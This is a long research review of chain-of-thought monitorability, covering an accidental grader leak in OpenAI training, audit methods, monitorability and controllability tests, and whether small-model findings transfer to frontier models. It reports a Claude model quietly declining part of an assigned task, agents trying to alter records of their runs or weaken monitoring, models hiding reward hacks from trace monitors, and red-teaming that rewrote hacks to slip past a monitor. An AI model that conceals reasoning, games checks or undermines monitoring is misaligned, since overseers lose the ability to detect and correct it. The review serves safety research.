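OpenAI built a system that detects when graders can see reasoning traces, ran it on its own past training, and found that traces had been exposed. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the leak was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for two reasons. Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' score on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. This is the closest any of these incidents came to a controlled experiment on a released model, but OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

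The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the leak had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, they would make up 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Over a long training run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its monitorability score would not change, because its other traces would stay the same.

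The comparison of graders could easily miss an effect of this size. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If slightly different instructions change 3% of verdicts, a further 1% change caused by the trace would not stand out.

The amount of training also matters. Frontier companies use so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the total in nearly all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI ran experiments to address this, and all but one applied pressure to the trace on more samples than the training of any affected model had. Various properties of the traces did not change. The reviewer found this compelling evidence about the properties OpenAI had studied, but thought that rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear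 sooner than other content. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the leak suppressed such admissions or other concerning statements.

That number is a judgment that no public evidence could confirm. The harm would also be unusual because, as the review points out, a monitor might still catch the model planning a damaging action while researchers lost the stray remarks that would have revealed its bad goals.

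### A partial refusal that went unnoticed

Oversight can also fail without any known pressure on the traces. Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned, and thezvi reports that Claude was willing to improve known methods but not to invent new ones. Claude didn't refuse openly, which would have been easy to deal with, and staff learned of the partial refusal three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. The delay doesn't show that Claude's traces were obfuscated, because a model can leave part of a task undone without writing down a plan to do so.

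### Developers' policies on training traces

Companies have only recently begun to say much about whether they train on reasoning traces. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, OpenAI said it did not train against them, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they did. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since described their positions.

Dragan and Popa use the accidental penalty to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists work on norms around reasoning traces among the Google DeepMind safety team's highlights of the past two years. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research program. It also reports that Astra-class models could evade its trace monitors, a finding based mostly on tests that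 instructed them to do so. OpenAI says it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability is central to the company's strategy against misalignment and "has no good substitute now".

Anthropic gives the most detail. It says that it does not train against any monitor that reads traces or activations, apart from the technical error and one deliberate exception. The deliberate exception was the use of filters that could read the traces to select some fine-tuning data from earlier models' transcripts. Anthropic also says that its training does not generally reward reasoning directly for looking a particular way.

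Anthropic acts on what its monitors find, which can put indirect pressure on traces. To limit this pressure, it tries to find the cause of a problem before fixing it, and it develops the fix using a separate test that recreates the problem. It then uses the original monitors as an independent check.

A red-teaming exercise shows why Anthropic keeps its training monitor out of the reward. Red-teamers gave Mythos Preview transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked it to rewrite them to make the hacks less noticeable. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to report a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Reinforcement learning against the monitor would give a model far more than 50 attempts, but would not let it read the monitor's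 reasoning.

Anthropic also tried to remove the incentive for concealment when it added training tasks that penalize misconduct such as gaining unauthorized access. These tasks reward the model only for avoiding the misconduct, not for completing the work. A violation that goes unpunished, whether hidden or open, therefore earns no more than behaving well.

These policies mainly concern rewards. They still allow fine-tuning on selected traces, which OpenAI used in o3's safety training and Anthropic uses when it starts training new models on older models' traces. They also don't prevent rewards on the answer from affecting the trace.

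### How outsiders could check

An auditor with access to the training data could begin by reading random samples of the exact input to the reward code. Redwood Research suggests that 100 samples would probably have revealed the leak that Anthropic estimated affected 8% of episodes. The chance of missing it would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.92 to the power of 100). But 100 samples would have only an 18% chance of finding a leak that affected 0.2% of episodes. An auditor would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding a leak at 0.1%, the level Anthropic is aiming for.

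A better test for rare leaks is to change the trace, leave the rest of the attempt alone and see whether the reward changes. A computer can do this for a very large number of attempts. Some graders score the same attempt slightly differently each time, so the auditor would have to look for differences larger than that. Redwood Research estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks.

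Developers could also publish a standard measure of how much a leak mattered. Redwood Research proposes dividing the average difference between the scores that graders give with and without the trace by the standard deviation of the reward during training. Readers could then easily distinguish a leak that changed scores by a ten-thousandth of their usual variation from one that changed them by a tenth. They would still need to know how much training took place, which companies treat as a trade secret.

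All these checks require access that only the developer can grant. Outsiders often can't read the full traces instead, because developers withhold them from users. One reason, according to thezvi, is that competitors could train their own models on the traces.

Some outside reviewers have had partial access. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed the unredacted text to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up a misunderstanding about Claude Opus 4. That model's traces had also been exposed to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

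The review of OpenAI's leak was useful partly because it took place before publication. The reviewer at Redwood Research could not evaluate key claims at first, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer still wrote that the final account would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence. Such a reader would need to see more of the data behind statements OpenAI made without showing evidence.

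## Measurements of how well frontier models can be monitored

Outsiders can rarely inspect a training run, but anyone who can read a model's traces can test the finished model. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute ran such tests repeatedly in the year to December 2026. The results were mostly reassuring at first but much less so later.

Some tests examine what a model writes when nobody has asked it to hide anything. In others, researchers tell the model to leave something out of its trace, or to work without a trace, to measure how well it could do so if it had a reason to.

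### Three types of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Each evaluation checks whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behavior, which may be misconduct, such as reward hacking, or something harmless, such as which method the model used.

| Type | Example | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
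| Intervention | The same question with and without a hint that points to one answer | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | A mathematics problem with only a few valid solutions, each using different theorems | Which solution the model followed |
| Outcome-property | A coding task with a reliable check for reward hacking | Whether the model hacked |

In an intervention test, the monitor has to find evidence in the trace that explains why the answer changed, not just notice that the model gave the hinted answer. For process tests, human experts first list the valid ways to solve each problem.

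Outcome-property tests for misconduct work only if the model misbehaves often enough to measure, so they may yield less data as alignment improves. Tests of harmless properties would still work, but it is not yet known how well they predict failures in real use.

None of the three types requires a complete record of the model's reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not fully faithful, because it omits a step the model used, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the calculation.

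### How the score works

OpenAI's main score is called g-mean², and it is the product that Yan and Hewitt also used:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose a model hacks in 50 of 200 attempts, and a monitor flags 40 of the hacks and 15 of the 150 honest attempts. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%, so its g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the model hacked in only 10 attempts and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, the score would still be 0.72. Accuracy is less useful because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 75% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, even though its g-mean² would be zero in both. A monitor that flags attempts at random can score at most 0.25, which it reaches by flagging half of them.

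Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. If the model gives the hinted answer 6 times without the hint and 24 times with it, the two rates are p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.8, and the total effect of the hint is

TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.6

Dividing this by p₁ gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers. The model would have given the other six anyway, so a monitor that finds no sign of the hint in them has not necessarily missed anything. The intervention version of g-mean² uses this ratio to allow for such cases.

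When a hint has no effect, p₁ will still exceed p₀ about half the time by chance. OpenAI originally kept every problem with a positive estimated effect, so some scores penalized the monitor for missing an effect that did not exist.

Guan and colleagues now split the attempts on each problem at random. They use 18 from each condition to test whether the effect exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, and the other 12 to calculate the score. If the model gives the hinted answer in 15 of 18 attempts with the hint and 3 of 18 without it, the estimated effect is 0.67 and the threshold is 0.24, so they keep the problem. With counts of 10 and 8, the effect is 0.11 and the threshold is 0.32, so they drop it. Using the same attempts to choose and score problems would favor those where the effect looked large by chance.

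The correction overturned an apparent finding about reinforcement learning, that a model seemed to learn to hide its deliberate mistakes late in a frontier training run. The finding came from an apparent fall in the score on a sandbagging test, but the model was hardly sandbagging by then, and many of its wrong answers were not the one the hint suggested. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualify from about step 600 onward, and OpenAI no longer reports a score for that part of the run.

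### What OpenAI found in 2025

OpenAI tested its own reasoning models up to GPT-5 Thinking and a few from other developers that show their full traces. It found most of them fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. The clearest exception to the good scores was very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning about pleasing the user is visible.

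**Longer reasoning.** Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI therefore tried to get more text from models by asking follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This made monitoring easier, especially when the original trace was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new trace behind it. Apparently the models revealed less in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

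OpenAI measured monitorability at successive points in two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. The early rise is consistent with what Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju saw in smaller models. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, but it called the runs "only two datapoints" and warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. The result does not cover runs in which a grader penalizes the trace, like the one Google disclosed.

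**Larger pretrained models.** OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability. A larger model does more computation per token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The results were consistent with this: a small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

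Choosing the small model requires more computation and sometimes sacrifices a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Developers could accept this tax where the stakes are high. However, the evidence for its size is weak, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

None of these measurements could show whether the models were able to hide their reasoning, because the models had no particular reason to do so.

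### Whether a model can control its trace

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, found that models have difficulty changing what their traces say when instructed to, an ability called controllability. The researchers could not easily create a model that would try to deceive its monitor, so they measured whether ordinary models could follow instructions about their traces.

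The test, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as writing the trace only in lowercase letters, adding a given word to every sentence or avoiding certain keywords. The Decoder gives the example of answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

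The 13 reasoning models scored low. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models current at the time. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.1%, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2%, and a Claude model reached 36.1%. OpenAI's maximum may be lower because it leaves out an older model.

Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the failures. The researchers found the result reassuring because a model hiding a plan would have to keep thinking about it while leaving revealing words out of a long trace. A model that cannot leave out "chromosome" on request would probably struggle to do that.

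Several of the trends were also encouraging. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but the gain shrank as models grew. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it also fell with reinforcement learning. The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, dropped by more than a factor of ten over its training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. The researchers also had a program search for prompts that would raise the scores further, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

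A model with low controllability can still learn through training to leave information out of its reasoning trace, because controllability covers only what a model can do deliberately when told to. The small models that learned to leave their hacks out of the trace were not instructed to do so, and neither was the model that left the patient's sex out of its reasoning in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid task. OpenAI also says that low controllability does not guarantee monitorability, because direct pressure on traces could still reduce monitorability.

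Low controllability scores may also be easy to raise. METR (2026) raised controllability to 8.8% with a small amount of fine-tuning. METR takes this as a sign that the ability was latent in the model and that accidental training pressure might bring it out. Frontier developers are unlikely to fine-tune a model to raise controllability, and METR had not yet tested whether the fine-tuning made the model harder to monitor.

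The score also combines abilities that matter to very different degrees. Writing in lowercase or adding a word to each sentence doesn't hide any content. If a test used ten kinds of instruction equally often, a model that always wrote in lowercase when asked but failed at everything else would score 10%. A model that could perfectly suppress one kind of content but failed at everything else would get the same score, though it would be much more worrying.

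*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) examined this problem in twelve models. The ability to suppress content was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. The ability to add content or change the style was mostly associated with higher monitorability, perhaps because models that follow such instructions also tend to write orderly traces. An increase in the overall score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of control improved.

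### Harder problems without a trace

The argument for relying on traces is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. No-trace capability, meaning the difficulty of the tasks a model can do without a trace, helps show which tasks that argument applies to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it by having models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. AISI expresses the difficulty of the problems a model can solve as the time a strong student competitor would need for them.

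In December 2026 the institute reported a large increase. The best model it had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model takes.

This does not mean that Astra could silently carry out every job that takes a person 40 minutes. A competition problem states everything the solver needs, whereas sabotaging software means opening files, running commands and responding to the results. A monitor can see those actions even if it can't see the reasoning. But a model could do much of the planning for a single step without writing it down.

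In the coding example with the flawed grader, a hack that worked 30% of the time without a written plan earned less than honest work. If a more capable model could make the same hack work 80% of the time without a plan, silent hacking would earn 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0.4 for honest work. The penalty on suspicious traces would then favor concealment again, even with the same monitor and grader.

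OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from November, traces the rise in no-trace capability to two sources, better pretraining and some changes in architecture. It measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

The average is over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, and each probability is the one the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. A plausible reason for the link with no-trace capability is that predicting text well sometimes requires working something out without writing down the steps. For example, to predict the number after an equals sign, a model has to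 do the calculation before it writes anything.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity later do better without a trace, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation across models cannot fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves from one generation to the next. If the link is causal, though, it creates an awkward problem. Developers can choose not to penalize traces, but lower perplexity is what pretraining is for.

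Astra reportedly uses the architectural change that has attracted the most attention. Forkast calls it recurrent depth, and draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends information through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. If a stack of 100 layers ran four times, the model could take up to 400 steps in sequence before writing a token, with no extra parameters. Looping would therefore weaken the main reason long chains of reasoning have to appear in the text.

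Neither of these causes is reinforcement learning. A developer could hide the trace from every grader, prevent rewards on the answer from changing the trace, and still produce a model whose traces reveal less than its predecessor's.

### More control, except in long traces

Controllability has also increased. Forkast reports a score of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. If these scores are comparable with those from March, Sol scored only slightly above the highest-scoring frontier model of that time, and nearly all of the increase came with Astra. The overall score still includes some harmless kinds of control. But Astra complies with most instructions about its trace, so its score no longer supports the argument that models can't control their traces.

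According to OpenAI's November study, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase controllability. In the March study, however, reinforcement learning sharply reduced OLMo's score. Both results could hold if the effect depends on what the model is trained to do. OLMo was trained only on mathematics, and that training did not reward it for following instructions. Frontier models train on a far wider range of tasks, many of which require close attention to the user's request, and that attention may carry over to the trace.

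Model-generated data could raise controllability because traces from an older model may pass on a controlled way of writing along with the reasoning.

OpenAI calls no-trace capability and controllability "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write one, and a model that can omit something from its trace when instructed may never do so on its own. The proxies can also miss a real decline in monitorability, since training can teach a model to leave out one particular thing without making it better at following instructions. The researchers still conclude from the two measures that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. This forecast is firmer and more pessimistic than the one OpenAI made in 2025, when it said only that larger training runs might cause problems.

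AISI tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty keeping it up when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words. The March study also found that models had less control over their reasoning as it got longer.

The way slips accumulate over a long trace may explain part of this. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting through each 1,000 words without a slip, and that slips are independent. It would complete a 30,000-word trace without a slip only 21% of the time (0.95 to the power of 30). At 99% per 1,000 words, that would rise to 74%. Modest improvements in control could therefore make long traces much less reliable as evidence, even though they look safe today.

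For now, a single slip in a long trace may be enough to alert an attentive monitor. The institute also tested whether models could evade monitors that see only their actions, and recent models did so more often than earlier ones. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

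### What models do without being told

High scores on these tests would matter less if models never used the abilities being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates having these abilities from using them by reporting monitorability under adversarial and non-adversarial conditions. The adversarial tests cover controllability and attempts to evade a monitor. The non-adversarial tests are like those of 2025, in which the model is not told to hide anything.

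OpenAI concludes overall that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Trace length may explain part of the decrease, since Astra may write less than Sol on the same task and shorter traces are generally less informative. It can't explain all of it, because the card also reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace.

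The comparison does not show what caused the decline, because Astra differs from Sol in capability and training, and reportedly in architecture. The decline could have occurred because the model no longer needs to write down some of its reasoning, because training taught it to leave something out, or both. To find out which, OpenAI would have to train versions of the same model that differ in only one of these three respects, as it did with pretraining size in 2025.

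Like Astra, Gemini 4 Argon shows a decline. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that it is less monitorable than the company's earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports.

Some models also change what they write when told about a monitor. OpenAI found that its agents then wrote noticeably less reasoning. This result falls between the two kinds of test because the researchers told the agents about the monitor but did not tell them to write less. The change is not necessarily an attempt to hide anything, since a model might tidy up a trace that has a known reader, as it would an answer. The effect on the monitor could be much the same in either case.

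Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such remarks show that the traces still contain information developers would want, but they also make the non-adversarial results harder to trust, because a model that expects an evaluation may reason more or less openly than it would in deployment.

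Evidence from real use is much scarcer. AISI gives no figures on how often models omit reasoning without being told to. OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents tried to alter records of their own runs or weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

This is the best sign so far that recent models do not routinely conceal misconduct in their traces, even if they could. But the sample is biased in a way that is hard to correct. Developers find many incidents by reading traces, so they are more likely to miss misconduct that the traces don't reveal, such as an agent altering its records without writing about it.

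In response, OpenAI now runs misalignment monitors on all of Astra's external work that involves tools, which it says takes significant computation. On such work, a monitor can check the model's actions as well as its reasoning trace.

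## Whether results from small open models carry over to frontier models

Most controlled experiments on reasoning traces use open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models that most need monitoring are far larger, and only their developers can retrain them. Whether results from a 7-billion-parameter model carry over to a frontier model depends partly on what they are used to predict.

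Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, can support the claim that penalizing suspicious traces leads a model to hide its hacks, which is a claim about the direction of the effect. It can also support a claim about the effect's size, since the monitor went from missing at most 8 hacks per 100 attempts to missing at least 43. The monitor's final accuracy was 28.5%. A frontier model might show an effect in the same direction but much smaller. The monitor's accuracy on that model could be almost anything, because it also depends on which monitor is used, the task and how often the model hacks.

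### The same direction with very different sizes

The broadest evidence on direction and size comes from finished models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model learns the user's political leaning either from the user's message or from a file that a tool returns. Among the answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the trace stated the decision to tailor the answer.

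All 15 models stated the preference more often when it was in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and 77 points for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Someone who had tested only OLMo would have predicted the right direction for GLM but overestimated the gap almost tenfold.

This count covers only answers that followed the preference, so it doesn't show how often a model followed it. OLMo seldom did so when the preference came from a tool. Gema and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all cases in which a model followed the preference without recording the decision. By this measure, the gap between tools and user messages ranged from 3 to 21 points. For the five largest models, the gap was between 6 and 17 points, well within the range for the smaller ones.

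The effect of a remedy was less predictable. When the researchers instructed the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. A developer who tried the instruction on one small model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about another. The study included no closed models, and it measured how finished models behave rather than the effects of a particular kind of training.

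### Scores that change with the test

Monitorability and faithfulness scores are even harder to generalize across models, because they can vary greatly between studies of the same model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, compared with 39% in an earlier study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a possible update to the hosted model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference.

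The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between two model sizes. Young graded the same responses twice, once with a Claude model and once with a combination of keyword rules and three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged hints, Claude grader | Acknowledged hints, keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 81.0% | 71.9% |

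The first grader scored the larger OLMo model as much more faithful than the smaller one, while the second scored it as somewhat less faithful. Across all 12 models, the number of parameters used per token explained only about 7% of the variation in the Claude grader's scores. Two dense models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, differed by almost 25 points. Training method and model family seem to matter more than size, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to separate these influences.

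### Size and no-trace capability

A larger model may follow the steps in its trace more reliably, but it may also do more of its reasoning before it has to write anything.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) measured both in 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps and wrote the contents of every box after each swap. Xin then replaced one written state with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. A model that relies on its text should carry the error into its answer.

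The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) carried the error through in 16% to 18% of cases, and the largest (14 billion) did so in 97% to 100%. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on four or more swaps. On two swaps, however, the accuracy of post-trained Qwen3 models without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest.

A model's ability at the task was a better predictor of its reliance on the text than its size was. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion tracked the boxes about equally well, and both carried the error through about 85% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was worse at tracking and carried the error through 73% of the time. A researcher who wants a small stand-in for a larger model should therefore probably choose one that matches the larger model's ability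 at the task. Xin ran the Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off, so the result concerns short worked steps rather than the long traces that reinforcement learning produces.

The range of tasks that frontier models can do without written steps has grown quickly, most recently with GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that if a small model can hide a hack that needs no written reasoning, a frontier model should be able to as well. A frontier model may also be able to hide things that a small model fails to hide because it has to write out its reasoning, as the larger of Anwar and colleagues' two models did on simple equations.

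### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the penalty experiments used dense models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1. Frontier models probably have a different design. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that closed frontier models are commonly believed to be mixture-of-experts models.

GPT-OSS-120B stores 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so it isn't obvious which dense model to compare it with. It resembles a small dense model in computation per token and a much larger one in stored knowledge. Sending tokens to different experts adds parameters but not layers, so it shouldn't by itself let a model carry out more steps in sequence before writing. A looped design like the one Astra reportedly has would let it do so. The difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models should therefore matter less for monitoring than other changes in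 architecture, but this is a prediction and not a measured result.

The available comparisons don't isolate the effect of a mixture-of-experts architecture on how often models acknowledge hints. In Young's survey, the six mixture-of-experts models acknowledged hints in 77% of cases on average, compared with 61% for the six dense models. But the mixture-of-experts models also answered more questions correctly without hints (85% compared with 75%), and most came from different developers than the dense models.

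*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares more closely matched pairs of models. The largest activation in a Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters was one-fourteenth the size of the largest in a dense Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion. A gap this large is a reason to retest probes when moving from one design to the other. However, we can't infer anything from it about what the models write, and the comparison covers only two pairs, in which the models may also have been trained differently.

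A proper test would train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data until they were equally capable, then apply the same rewards and penalties to both. It would need several random seeds for each model, because Zhou and Tao's results varied widely from seed to seed.

### Differences in training

Academic experiments use far less reinforcement learning than frontier training runs. Zhou and Tao trained for 120 steps on 400 programming problems, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A longer run gives a model more time to find a hack that the monitor misses, and gives the wording of its traces more time to drift.

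However, the pressure on traces is usually weaker in frontier training. The small experiments typically apply a penalty to every attempt, while the affected grader in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training scored only 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no effect there, which doesn't contradict the small-model results, but developers can't use those results to determine how much accidental exposure is safe.

The kind of training can matter as much as the amount. Reinforcement learning on mathematics sharply reduced the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but OpenAI later reported that reinforcement learning can increase it. Extrapolating from OLMo would have given the wrong direction for the effect OpenAI reported.

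Frontier models and small models distilled from R1 may both inherit habits from other models' traces that they were trained on before reinforcement learning. An experiment that starts from different traces may therefore give a different result even if the reward is the same.

### Differences in testing

Hosting and sampling can create differences unrelated to training. R1's illegibility score, for example, fell by almost half with a new host. Compression had a smaller effect when Xin stored the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 4 bits, which reduced the share of altered steps that the model carried through from 91% to 87%. Gema and colleagues found that both GPT-OSS models recorded their decisions to follow a preference more often when they reasoned for longer, but the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear improvement.

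Frontier models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In the same study, 11 of the 15 models mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 5% of responses under every condition. When the user's message stated the preference directly, the rate was 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling, which both have about a trillion parameters. In 96% of episodes of a different test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognizes an evaluation may behave well during it and differently once deployed. Test results may therefore be a better guide to deployed behavior for a small model that rarely suspects a test than for a frontier model.

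### The case for transfer

The strongest evidence that results carry over to frontier models comes from penalizing suspicious reasoning. In several experiments by different groups, small open models trained with such a penalty learned to leave their hacks out of the trace. A penalty that Google applied by accident had a similar effect. That run was small, but it took place in a frontier developer's own training system.

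Theory also predicts that the effect will go in the same direction in models of any size, as long as hacking without mentioning it in the reasoning trace gets more reward than doing the task honestly. A more capable model may do the task well enough to have no reason to hack, but it may also be better at hacking without mentioning it.

The small-model result was a good warning of the effect but would have been a poor guide to its size. Google's model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end of the run, while the monitor in Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment became nearly useless. However, the two experiments used different measures, lengths of training and penalty strengths.

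### The case against transfer

Researchers did not predict o3's strange vocabulary from experiments on small models. Nobody has reproduced phrases like "vantage illusions parted" in an open model with a known training procedure. Meta saw gibberish spread while training its Code World Model, but that is a broader problem than o3's repetition of the same few English words. The obfuscated traces in Anwar and colleagues' experiments were easy to read, so a researcher who knew only those experiments would have expected frontier traces to become misleading but remain readable.

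Frontier models also change so quickly that an experiment that matched those of 2025 may be a poor guide to those of late 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models had little control over their reasoning traces, but by September Astra followed most instructions about its trace.

The same is true of monitors that read only a model's actions. The AI Security Institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Even so, the rate is more than three times that of the earlier models, and a small-model experiment would have treated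 it as constant.

### Prompted hacks and learned hacks

A test can also mislead if it uses the right model but artificial misconduct. The easiest way to get examples of reward hacking is to tell a model to cheat. Zhou and Tao report that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on such prompted hacks may miss hacking that a model learns through reinforcement learning.

One plausible reason is that a model instructed to cheat may restate the instruction, look for a flaw and explain how to use it. A model that was rewarded thousands of times in training for storing test answers may store them without discussing it. A monitor that has learned to recognize such discussion would then catch the prompted hack but miss the learned one.

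The warning applies to some of the experiments that support transfer, because Anwar and colleagues used fine-tuning and hints to start some of the hacking. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behavior, so these cases are closer to learned hacking than cases where a model is simply told to hack. Tests of controllability have a similar weakness, because they measure what a model does when told to control its trace. Google's accident is useful evidence partly because researchers did not set it up.

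### Finding by finding

The table applies the three distinctions to the main results. "Frontier" includes evidence from inside a frontier developer, even when the model was small.

| Finding | Small-model evidence | Frontier evidence | Verdict on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizing suspicious reasoning makes misconduct quieter | Several groups produced it, with results that vary by seed and monitor | In Google's run, unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Direction transfers, size does not |
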